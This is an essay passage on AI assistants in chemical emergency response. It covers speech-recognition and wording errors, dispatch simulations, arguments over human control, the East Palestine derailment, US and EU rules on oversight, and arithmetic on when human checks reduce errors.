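On average, the models lost about 26 points between the first row and the second, before the participants had to judge anything. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with incomplete information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in answer to a question from the model. But missing information doesn't explain every failure. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

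The participants had the facts in writing and were in no danger. A frightened caller would probably leave out more details, although a trained call-taker would also ask more questions.

### Speech recognition is weakest on the important words

A speech recognition system uses both the sounds in a recording and what it has learned about which words usually go together. When the sound is unclear, it tends to produce a likely word. This works well for ordinary conversation but badly for names of streets, drugs or chemicals that rarely appeared in its training data.

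The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. The best system has a rate of about 2% when people read aloud and 5% to 12% when they speak spontaneously, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026).

Radio speech is much harder to transcribe. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (Chaparala, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates of 34% to 44% for two leading open systems, Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, on police radio from Baltimore and Chicago. Further training on the systems' own filtered transcripts lowered the best error rate to 30.5%. In preliminary experiments, training on recordings from a different city sometimes made the results worse, so a fire service could not assume that a system adapted to another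 city's radio would work on the service's own recordings.

It would help if a system at least flagged its bad transcripts. In Chaparala and colleagues' roughly 24 hours of recordings, the average transcript had around 40% of its words wrong, but filtering by the system's own confidence removed less than two hours. A separate language model that judged whether each transcript was plausible did better, but the transcripts it accepted still had error rates of about 30%.

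Medical recordings are not much easier. The best of four systems in *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of recordings of emergency medical work, had an error rate of 31%, though on a sample of only ten.

An error rate averaged over all words can also hide the errors that matter. For *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States to say street names. The 15 speech recognition systems they tested got 39% of the names wrong on average, according to the AI company Together AI. Chemical names are probably at least as hard, since most people say them less often than street names. Drug names are a close comparison. In one study included in the scoping review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, systems almost never transcribed "metoprolol succinate", a heart drug, correctly.

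Someone may answer "Is he breathing?" with only "mm-hm" or "uh-uh." The same review describes tests in which systems from Google and Amazon failed on these sounds more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them.

Speech recognition also gets numbers wrong. In *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024), a study of Chicago police radio, one of Whisper's most common errors was writing "twenty" for "two". In a UN number, this may produce an extra digit, which software can catch because UN numbers always have four digits. Replacing one digit with another is more dangerous because it can produce another valid number. For example, UN 1005 is ammonia, but UN 1006 is compressed argon, which is not toxic.

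Noise makes all of this worse. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) tested six systems on 99 artificial German emergency conversations mixed with background noise. The systems coped with moderate noise, but when the noise was slightly louder than the speech, word error rates were about 20 percentage points higher than in the quietest recordings. In crowded indoor noise, "intravenous" became "intranasal" and "oxygen mask" became "oxygen mass". Yet noise hardly changed the scores from an automatic comparison of overall meaning, so a transcript can be close to the original overall and still give the wrong route for a drug. The synthetic voices had none of the hesitation or pain in a real call.

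Real callers also break off and start again. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), speech recognition accuracy was 73% to 78% on broken-off or repeated phrases but only 30% to 56% on broken-off or repeated words. But the speakers who stumbled most did not consistently have the worst transcripts overall, so the errors cannot simply be blamed on distress.

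Text messages don't depend on a microphone, but they have a similar problem with language. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited an emergency call centre in Ohio that had begun using machine translation for texts in 55 languages. The system supported only formal standard Arabic, which people rarely use in texts. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data. The staff prefer voice calls where possible, partly because they can hear background noise and distress.

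### The right words can lead to the wrong category

Everyday words often have several technical meanings. An American caller who reports a truck leaking "gas" may mean gasoline, propane or a vapour the caller can't name. Even a perfect transcript doesn't show which one the caller means. Gasoline is a liquid and needs a different guide from the other two.

A model may also treat the way someone talks as evidence about the problem. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three styles: as a clinician would write them, as a patient with money and work troubles might tell them, and as a patient might in terms of family and tradition. The retellings kept the original facts, according to an automatic check and three doctors. All 12 models tested did worse on the patients' versions, giving 26% more wrong answers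 on average.

In one case, the clinical version states that the patient has no hallucinations, while the patient's version is "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the clinical version, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, but given the patient's version, 8 of 11 chose a form of dementia that typically involves hallucinations, even though the patient had denied having them.

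The style may not be the only cause of the gap. The patients' versions were also at least twice as long, used the first person, and often added details such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences and found that none accounted for the gap. But they also generated the patients' versions with a setting that allowed more random variation, and did not test the effect of that setting separately.

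In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, slang or anxious wording to patients' messages. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, such changes made models 7% to 9% more likely to suggest that patients look after themselves at home. Slang and dramatic language had the largest effect.

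*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared models with doctors. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the doctors on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell 10 points when the patient's language became more colourful. To check that the rewording had not changed the medical content, the team also looked only at cases where most doctors gave the same advice for both versions. In those cases, averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell 3.6 points and that of two other models fell 13 or more, while the doctors' accuracy hardly changed.

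The two studies disagree about the direction of the error. The earlier one found that informal wording led models to recommend too little care, while the later one found that models recommended too much, and often even more after rewording. The studies used different models and reference answers, which may explain the disagreement. An emergency service therefore can't correct for slang by adding a fixed safety margin.

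The effect of emotion is also uncertain. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test with simulated consultations, broken or non-native English lowered accuracy, but the patient's emotional state made only a modest difference. In one example, a patient with little education talked about "eating too much salt", and the model responded with vague stomach complaints. When a better-educated version of the patient described rapid weight gain and swelling, a question from the model identified the problem.

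### A correct reply can still fail

The largest loss of relevant conditions in Bean and colleagues' experiment came after the model had replied. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these suggestions were right, compared with 39% of the conditions that participants listed at the end. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

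Long replies may add to the trouble. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited model-written answers to questions about cataract surgery in India. They generally found the answers accurate but complained that the model turned one or two sentences into several paragraphs, which they thought could confuse patients.

A similar reply about the ammonia truck might correctly mention the general guide's 100 metres, the table's 150 metres and 1.8 kilometres downwind. A commander who glances at it between radio calls may take the first number. Commanders know what an isolation distance is, so they should interpret an answer better than Bean's participants did, but they have less time to read it.

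### How DispatchMAS sorts a call

Emergency medical dispatchers already deal with incomplete accounts by following a script, which sets out what to ask, in what order, and what to advise for each type of complaint. In *DispatchMAS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a simulation in which one language model plays the caller and another plays a dispatcher following such a script.

Each time the caller speaks, a classifier reads the conversation so far and chooses one of 32 complaints or a fallback category called "Lack of Information". If it chooses a complaint, the system looks up the instructions for that complaint in a trusted collection and adds them to what the dispatcher model reads. These instructions shape the model's next questions and advice. Because the classifier runs after every turn, it can correct an early mistake later in the call.

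The fallback is sensible because it gives the system an alternative to guessing. Suppose the ammonia call begins with "there's an awful smell and a man can't stop coughing". If the classifier immediately chose a breathing complaint, the dispatcher model might tell the driver to sit the man up and stay with him, which would keep both of them in the gas. Choosing "Lack of Information" would instead let the model ask what else the driver can see. Li and colleagues list "premature misclassification" and "question overload" among the system's failures.

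Four doctors rated 100 simulated calls. The dispatcher model contacted the correct other services in 94% of calls, told callers in 97% to ring back if necessary, and gave advice in 91%. The doctors rated the number of questions less favorably, as only acceptable in 37% of calls. More questions do not necessarily help. In *MedRoundsQA*, diagnostic accuracy barely improved after a short interview.

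These results are weak evidence about real callers. The callers were simulated by language models whose way of speaking was based partly on five real emergency transcripts, which the dispatcher model also had. Both models drew on the same body of medical knowledge, so the callers may have described their problems in terms that fit the 32 categories unusually well. The simulation had no audio, so there was no noise or faulty transcription. Response times were calculated from the number of utterances. The results include no comparison with human dispatchers or with the same model without the categories, so they don't show how much the categories helped.

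Bean and colleagues tested this kind of substitution by replacing their participants with language models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did. They also found different scenarios hard.

Sorting an account into fixed fields can also lose information. Singh and colleagues had models extract the facts of a case into a form and then answer from the form alone. This narrowed the accuracy gap between cases written in clinical language and those in patient language, but mainly because accuracy on the clinical versions fell the most. The form kept only 72% to 80% of the facts. It had no field for exposures, which would be the most important field in a chemical incident.

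Rewriting the patient's account as clinical prose halved the gap and was 7 points more accurate than the form. But 34% of the rewritten patient accounts gave an age that the patient had not stated in figures, usually a wrong one, and many contained an invented measurement or dose. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the original words in view of the clinician. A dispatch system should do the same, so that the call-taker can see that the caller said "awful smell" and that "ammonia" was the model's guess.

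### Radio rules, read-back and spelling

Scripts help with callers, but responders also have to understand each other. Many police and fire services use short number codes on the radio, such as "10-4" for "understood". Code meanings vary between agencies, so the US National Incident Management System tells responders to use plain language when several agencies work together.

Plain language should help software too. Chaparala and colleagues note that systems may transcribe the same radio code as "ten four", "10-4" or "104". They converted these variants to one form before counting errors, which substantially reduced the error rates. A hazmat assistant needs the same step for UN numbers, since a firefighter might say 1005 as "ten oh five" or "one zero zero five".

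Some codes are still useful. A local radio code confuses people from the next county, but a UN number means the same thing to every crew that has the ERG.

Aviation has a further safeguard called read-back, in which the pilot repeats the important parts of a controller's instruction and the controller listens for differences. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, built a speech model that can check whether the pilot repeated an instruction correctly. It identified who was speaking 96.6% of the time, but its word error rate was 16.7%, or about one word in six, and the evidence for the read-back check consists of case studies. At that error rate, it would presumably raise false alarms and miss some real mistakes. It might still be useful as an extra check alongside the controller.

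Read-back takes a few seconds and needs no AI. It catches errors in transmission, but not errors that the speaker made earlier. If a firefighter misreads a dirty placard through binoculars, a perfect read-back will confirm the wrong number.

Reading a number back works better if the reply includes something the speaker did not say. If a firefighter reports "one zero zero five" and the system transcribes it as "one zero zero six", a tired firefighter may not notice the error when only the number is repeated. If the reply is "one zero zero six, compressed argon", a firefighter who has noticed a choking smell probably will. Adding the name matters because UN numbers have no built-in error check. CAS numbers, which chemical databases use, end in a digit calculated from the others, so software can detect many mistakes.

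Spelling helps when the caller has a chemical's name but no number. Sodium chloride is table salt, while sodium chlorate is a strong oxidiser that can make a fire much worse, and the two sound nearly the same over a bad radio. Spelling the end of the name with the radio alphabet distinguishes them in a few seconds. A call-taker should ask for a number or spelling only if the caller can read it from where they are, and should never send a bystander towards the leak to find it.

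The translation service in Ohio has no read-back. The dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation but usually cannot read the original. The person texting could spot a mistranslation, but the service doesn't show them the translation or the language it detected, or tell them that a machine is translating.

### Several candidates, then a short reply

A system should show when the evidence fits more than one substance. Alternatives help software. In *Auto Review* (2025), a model extracted information from phone calls more accurately when it received several possible transcripts instead of one. A bare list of alternatives is less useful to people, as Bean's participants showed.

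A list would probably work better if each candidate came with something the crew could check from a distance. Chlorine and ammonia both have a sharp smell and make people cough, but chlorine is yellow-green and stays low, while ammonia gas has no colour of its own. It is therefore better for the assistant to ask whether the cloud is coloured than to reply with a ranking and percentages.

Until the crew identifies the chemical, it can use the largest isolation distance among the candidates. But one candidate may call for water and another may react violently with it, so there is no cautious default. In that case, the system should report the conflict and the crew should phone a chemist.

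Once the substance is clear, the reply can be short and always in the same order. For the ammonia truck it might be:

> The chemical is UN 1005, anhydrous ammonia. The area within 150 metres in every direction should be isolated, and people up to 1.8 kilometres downwind should be protected. Water should not be put on the leak. These distances assume a highway tank truck at night in low wind.

None of these studies tested a fixed order, so the case for one is indirect. Omissions were a typical fault in both ChEmREF and the first-aid test, and a reader who expects a prohibition in fourth place can see when it is missing. The last sentence lets the commander notice a wrong assumption about the wind. The format should also leave room for facts that fit none of the slots, given what Singh's form left out.

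### Do newer models make fixed forms unnecessary?

Some of these precautions may look outdated. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) argues that language models have learned to connect everyday language with medical terms by training on vast numbers of forum posts in which people describe their problems in their own words. It also argues that these models handle typing errors better than earlier software. Even ChEmREF's older models did comparatively well on synonyms.

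Speech recognition has also improved. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of current dictation systems, Google's Gemini had a total error rate of under 3% on English speech with a fan running. Language models can also make sense of poor transcripts. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) found that they could usually tell which aircraft was calling and what its pilot intended, even when the transcript had many wrong words. Giving the models background information about the setting helped.

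Many of the worst results also come from models that are now old or small. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Singh and colleagues tested only open models with up to 24 billion parameters. The larger models they tested were just as sensitive to the patient's voice as the smaller ones, but the range of sizes is too narrow to predict how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

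I don't expect those models to confuse a denial of "phantoms" with a hallucination very often, but other problems remain. Fan noise is mild compared with a siren or a bad radio link, and the police radio results are from 2026. Several words of a call usually show a pilot's intention, so a model can miss one word and still identify the intention, but it can't work out a missed digit in a UN number from the other words.

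A newer model can also understand the words and still guess badly at what they leave out. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The model rated the symptoms as almost equally severe in every language, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of English and Arabic runs and in no Japanese or Hindi runs.

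The error seems to have come from the model guessing where the patient was. Adding one sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the figure by up to 77 percentage points for the other languages, and placing an English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered it from 30% to 7%. These results cover only one model and one set of symptoms. Still, a required field for the patient's location would probably have prevented the error, while better language skills would not have.

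So callers should be able to talk however they like, and newer models will probably interpret them more accurately than the models in most of these studies did. The fixed forms are still worth keeping for the few items where a plausible guess can go unnoticed: the location, the UN number, the distances and the things a crew must not do.

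## Why keep a human expert in charge?

The usual view in the fire service is that an AI system may help but a person must decide. For example, FireRescue1's *AI is an assistant, not an automator* (2026) reports that Dan Chuparkoff urged fire leaders to use AI for routine work but to keep judgment, accountability and decision-making human. This view leaves open how much of the decision the person actually has to make.

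The arguments for human control do not all support the same arrangement. Suppose the ammonia system has worked out which streets to evacuate. If the commander has only a veto, the system drafts the order and the commander accepts or rejects it. If the system is limited to advice, it recommends an area and the commander writes the order. With full human authorship, the commander works out the order from the evidence, and the system may fetch ERG pages or check arithmetic but recommends nothing.

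### What the commander can see

A system can use only the information people enter and what its sensors and databases contain. The commander may see vapour running along a ditch towards a nursing home, or remember that the footbridge on the evacuation route is closed. Nobody would think to type in most details like these. The system can't list the facts it is missing, so its answer looks the same whether or not those facts matter.

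Information about an emergency also arrives late. Chemistry World reports that the organisers of the Humber Bridge exercise held back details of the chemicals for as long as possible and released them gradually, because crews learn them that way in real incidents. A correct answer from the system can become wrong within minutes, and someone at the scene is often the first to notice.

However, the commander of a large incident may be in a command post far from the leak and learn about it by radio. Software can take in readings from gas detectors and weather stations more easily than a busy person. Local knowledge therefore matters a lot for choosing evacuation routes or attempting a rescue, but hardly at all for looking up a UN number.

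Where local knowledge does matter, it is a reason to limit the system to advice. Letting the commander veto the system's orders is probably not enough, because a commander who is handed a finished order has little reason to think about the ditch. But the commander doesn't need to write the order unaided, because someone who knows about the ditch can still benefit from a recommendation.

### Rare cases and permanent mistakes

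Most traditional hazmat incidents are infrequent and extremely high-risk, according to Chemistry World. Because they are rare, there is little data for training or testing an AI system, and the most unusual incidents may be unlike anything in that data. If the system makes a mistake, people may die before anyone can correct it.

A person can recognise an unfamiliar situation, stop and phone someone. Ed Sullivan, who heads chemical and response training at the company that runs Britain's National Chemical Emergency Centre, tells trainees that the course won't make them chemists but will help them build a "black book" of people to call. The models in ChEmREF, by contrast, usually gave a single substance for a formula, although some formulas match more than one.

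But people also get little practice with rare incidents. Fire services train mainly for house fires and car crashes, so a commander may face a first large ammonia leak with little relevant experience. Putting a person in charge therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision, and nobody should take an irreversible step based on one untested judgement, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

The risk of permanent harm supports giving a human expert a veto when doing nothing is the safer default. If the system proposes blowing open a tank and nobody approves, the tank stays shut. But a delayed gas warning may also lead to permanent injuries, so the same reasoning can favour sending the warning automatically.

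### When do two judgements beat one?

Suppose the system and the commander each pick the wrong guide in 5% of incidents. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 0.25% of incidents (0.05 × 0.05). But a dirty placard could mislead them both. If half of each one's mistakes come from shared causes like this, both are wrong in about 2.6% of incidents, roughly ten times as often. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes shared mistakes even more likely.

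If the commander and the system are each wrong in 5% of incidents, and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is wrong in 9.5% of incidents. Their disagreement shows that there is a mistake, but not whose it is. If the commander's answer always prevails, the final error rate is 5% with or without the system. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the same rule produces a 5% error rate, compared with 1% if the system's answer were always used.

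The benefit therefore depends on someone checking further after a disagreement, such as by rereading the placard or phoning a chemist. This supports a veto that pauses the action until that check is done, and asking for the commander's opinion before showing the system's answer, but offers little support for full authorship, because a commander working alone provides only one judgement.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

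People who live near a chemical leak are entitled to ask who decided what to do, and why. Investigators can question a human expert under oath, and the expert's employer can discipline or remove them. Knowing they may have to explain a decision also gives the expert a reason to make it carefully. None of this works on software, although it can work on the people who made or bought it.

Some decisions also have no technically correct answer. Commanders may have to judge whether a casualty can still be saved or whether a crew would be risking its life to recover a body. Stephen Yao, a chemist at Bureau Veritas, told Chemistry World that everyone at a chemical spill, including the fire service and the company that owns the chemical, will have their own interests. He added that the best way forward isn't always "black and white". Someone with public authority should settle such conflicts.

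Someone must be able to answer for decisions of this kind, which is a reason for a human to write them in full. A commander with only a veto could honestly say little more than "nothing looked wrong with the draft", which is a poor reason for having sent a crew into the gas. The argument is weaker for technical questions, because a software company can answer for an error in its distance table. Holding the commander responsible is also fair only if they had the information, time and power to decide otherwise.

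### Would the public accept a machine's decision?

Residents may be more willing to evacuate if a fire chief takes responsibility for the order, and more forgiving if it turns out to have been unnecessary. A scandal over an unsupervised AI system could also lead a fire service to abandon it, even if it was saving lives.

This prediction about how people would behave may be wrong. People in some earthquake zones already receive automatic warnings on their phones, because nobody could approve each one in the few seconds available. Residents may care more about whether earlier warnings were right than about who sent them.

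Even if the prediction is correct, it supports only giving a named person a veto. A figurehead who approved everything might reassure the public just as well as an expert, so public acceptance is a weak reason to insist on giving an expert real control.

### The case against a human gatekeeper

The person in charge of a chemical incident is often not an expert on chemicals. US federal rules require an incident commander to have at least 24 hours of training, while chemists usually advise by phone. If an expert must approve technical advice, responders therefore have to wait for one, but if only the commander's approval is required, the person approving the advice may lack the relevant knowledge.

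Waiting for a commander to approve a warning can put people in danger. In a wind of 10 km/h, gas could travel the 1.8 kilometres of the ammonia truck's downwind zone in about eleven minutes. If approval takes ten minutes, people at the far edge have about one minute to act, and the gas has already reached people closer in. An automatic system that is less accurate than the commander could still save lives if its wrong warnings did less harm than the delay.

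People make mistakes too, especially when they are tired or frightened. In the later study by Gourabathina and colleagues, even GPT-4o slightly outperformed the doctors on the original cases. As systems improve, a person who overrides them will more often replace a right answer with a wrong one, unless they are good at noticing the cases where the system fails.

The person in charge may also have control in name only and take the blame when the system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a person with limited control over an automated system protects the system's reputation by absorbing the blame. *Moral crumple zones*, an Observer newspaper column about the idea, mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air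 France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, a mistake that the panel made much easier.

An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a job of watching a machine that rarely needed help. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

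A hazmat system could put a commander in the same position. It might show a distance and an "approve" button but not the wind reading used to calculate it. If the reading was wrong, the log would still record that the commander had approved the order.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues more broadly against relying on such approvals. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the checking the policies expect. The policies then create a false sense of security and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for algorithms that they should perhaps not be using at all. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comment that oversight fails partly because reviewers have many cases and little time.

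Green concludes that if people can't catch a system's mistakes, the agency may have to do without the system rather than let it run unsupervised. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it. Under such a policy, Seattle would need evidence for its assurance that its dispatchers still make the decisions.

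### East Palestine

The derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, shows what can happen when a person has formal authority but depends on others for the facts, although no AI system was involved. On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Five tank cars contained vinyl chloride, a flammable gas that causes cancer and is used to make PVC plastic.

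The railway and its contractors feared that the vinyl chloride had begun to polymerize, meaning its molecules were linking into long chains. This reaction releases heat, which can raise the pressure in a closed tank until it bursts. They recommended a "vent and burn", in which a crew uses explosives to make holes in the tank cars and then burns the contents in a pit. The incident commander, local fire chief Keith Drabick, agreed, and the crew carried it out on 6 February.

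The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in June 2024 that the vent and burn had not been necessary to prevent an explosion from polymerization. OxyVinyls, which made the vinyl chloride, had sent experts to the scene. They testified that they were certain polymerization was not happening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024).

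Drabick did not know about their assessment when making the decision. At a hearing covered by the public radio station WYSU (2023), Drabick regretted not having the information and said "the more information you have the better prepared you are". Another option was to let the tank cars cool. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate that the officials weighing what to do were never told about this option. The Ohio governor's press secretary confirmed that nobody had presented it to the governor, as The Vindicator's *DeWine, railroad attack Senate testimony* (2024) reports.

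The railway disputes much of this. Norfolk Southern (2024) defended the decision in a statement on the day the NTSB announced its findings. The accounts differ on four main points:

| Question | NTSB and other witnesses | Norfolk Southern and its contractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the vinyl chloride polymerizing? | No; the OxyVinyls experts were certain | OxyVinyls staff gave conflicting advice, and the company's own safety data sheet warned that it could |
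| Was there an alternative? | Yes, letting the tank cars cool | No; the cars were too damaged to move or unload, and their pressure relief devices had failed |
| Why did Drabick not hear from OxyVinyls? | The railway did not pass on its view | OxyVinyls staff were in the same building and could have spoken up |
| How long did Drabick have? | 13 minutes for the final decision | About 20 hours' notice that a vent and burn might be necessary |

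The railway's case has some support. It was advised by two of the three US firms that the Chlorine Institute, an industry body, had certified to respond to vinyl chloride emergencies. Robert Wood of Norfolk Southern testified that temperatures inside the cars had kept rising after the fires beneath them went out, according to WFMJ's *NTSB holds hearing on East Palestine derailment* (2023). But an NTSB investigator pointed to a car whose temperature had fallen before the burn. Drew McCarty, who worked for one of the contractors, acknowledged that the data conflicted, but said any misstep would have put the community at risk. According to WYSU, McCarty and others also said they had seen physical signs of polymerization.

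Both claims about time could be true. Twenty hours' notice that an action may be necessary gives a commander time to prepare, but not the reasons against it. Norfolk Southern's claim that OxyVinyls had every opportunity to speak is less convincing. Drabick could hardly ask about a disagreement he didn't know existed, and the railway knew that the advice conflicted. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that at the NTSB's meeting, Homendy called the railway's statement "insulting" and board member Thomas Chapman called the decision-making process "very much flawed".

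Drabick's choice can be understood as a comparison of risks. If the burn is certain to cause harm B, and waiting carries a probability p of an uncontrolled explosion that would cause harm E, burning is better than waiting when p is greater than B/E. For example, if an explosion would be 20 times as harmful as the burn, burning makes sense when the chance of an explosion is above 5%. According to the Los Angeles Times, Ohio's governor and the responders believed that day that an explosion was probably imminent, and the burn was reasonable given that belief.

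The OxyVinyls assessment would have removed the main reason for thinking p was high, although damage to the cars might still have left some risk. Waiting would also have provided more temperature readings, while the burn could not be undone. Drabick needed to know that the experts disagreed about p, even if nobody could yet say who was right.

The East Palestine derailment supports the case for human expertise, because the OxyVinyls staff knew something that was not obvious from the documents. An AI system that answered from the safety data sheet would probably have repeated the warning about polymerization. This would have looked like independent support for the burn, although it added no new evidence. The agreement between the two contractors has a similar weakness, since both were working for the railway and looking at the same tank cars.

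The case also shows that having a person in charge can help very little. Drabick was at the scene and had the authority to refuse, as people who argue for human control usually recommend, but neither made up for the missing information. A commander who sees only an AI system's final recommendation would be in much the same position, and being able to reject it would not reveal what the system had left out.

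Having a human decision-maker also did not make it obvious who was responsible. Drabick had the final decision, but Pennsylvania officials had deferred to Norfolk Southern on their side of the border, according to testimony reported by Vellucci (2023) in *Pa. Senate committee hears 5 hours of testimony on East Palestine derailment*. As the official who had approved the burn, Drabick could easily have ended up in a position like the one Elish describes. The NTSB instead directed its main criticism at the railway, but only after an investigation that lasted more than 16 months and included public hearings, which is more scrutiny than most incidents receive.

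Software could most clearly have sped up a simpler part of the response, which was sending responders the list of the train's contents. The NTSB found that Norfolk Southern's delay in sending it had increased the danger to responders and the public. The railway now shares these lists and train locations through RapidSOS, a digital platform that connects to more than 16,000 emergency response agencies. This saves time at the start of an incident without giving software any part in the decision.

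### What US law asks of the commander

The main US rule, paragraph (q) of the federal hazardous-waste operations standard (29 CFR 1910.120), puts the senior emergency response official responding to an emergency in charge of the incident command system. In Ohio, which has no federally approved workplace safety plan of its own, the Environmental Protection Agency applies the same requirements to local government responders, including volunteers.

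The commander must identify all hazardous substances and conditions, as far as possible, and carry out appropriate emergency operations. The commander must also limit the number of people in the danger area and make sure that protective equipment suits the hazards. Where there may be an inhalation hazard, responders must wear breathing apparatus with its own air supply until the commander determines from air monitoring that less protection is safe. A model's estimate of the gas concentration would not replace this monitoring.

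The rule doesn't mention AI, but it requires the individual in charge to address, as appropriate, the "use of any new technologies". So a commander who relies on an AI system still has to consider whether it suits the incident. The rule includes no guidance on how a fire chief with 24 hours of hazmat training should judge a language model.

It also provides for a human veto. The commander must appoint a safety officer who understands the operations under way. If the safety officer judges that an activity involves imminent danger, they can change, suspend or stop it, and must immediately tell the commander what needs correcting. This second judgement can be useful because it comes from someone other than the person running the operation.

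Specialists who give the commander technical advice must receive training or demonstrate their competence every year. But this requirement doesn't guarantee that their advice reaches the commander directly, which was the problem at East Palestine. Norfolk Southern itself now supports requiring everyone involved to voice concerns directly to the unified command, the group of organisations that jointly managed the response.

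The standard exists to protect workers and doesn't cover when a commander should evacuate a town. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, enforces it against employers rather than individual employees. An injured resident may still be able to bring a claim against a commander or fire service under other laws.

### What EU law asks of those who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, with duties that fall mainly on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

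- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A dispatcher who can override the system but has no time to think would probably not meet this standard. These requirements answer part of Green's criticism, but the Act doesn't require an organisation to prove in advance that its overseers catch mistakes.

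Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each output. For some remote biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene, if that suits the risk, so the Act requires something closer to a human veto than to human authorship.

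Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or decide which calls get help first. It also covers systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. Software that classified the driver's call about the ammonia truck would fall under Annex III, although the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk.

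These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include Articles 14 and 26.

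Even after that date, the emergency-call entry may not cover an assistant that gives a commander isolation distances at the scene, because it neither classifies calls nor dispatches crews. Unless another part of the Act applies, Article 14 would then require human oversight for software that sorts emergency calls but not for software that recommends how far to move people from the gas.

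## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Human control protects people near a spill only if the person in charge notices when the system is wrong. That person must also accept most of the system's correct answers, because overriding a correct answer adds a mistake. How well the person must do both depends on how often the system errs.

### When does a check lower the error rate?

Suppose a system gives a wrong answer in a share e of cases. The person checking it catches a share d of the wrong answers and corrects them, but also overrides a share f of the right answers and replaces them with wrong ones. The remaining errors are the system's mistakes that the person missed, e(1 − d), plus the mistakes that the person added, (1 − e)f:

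error rate of the pair = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without the person, the error rate would be e. The check lowers it only when the person removes more mistakes than they add, so ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. The break-even value of e is f/(d + f).

If the person catches half of the system's mistakes and wrongly overrides 2% of its right answers, the results are as follows:

| System alone | Mistakes the person misses | Mistakes the person adds | Pair |
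| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Here, having a person check the system reduces errors only if the system's own error rate is above about 3.8%. The person would remove a third of the errors from a system with a 10% error rate, but would more than double the errors of a system with a 1% error rate.

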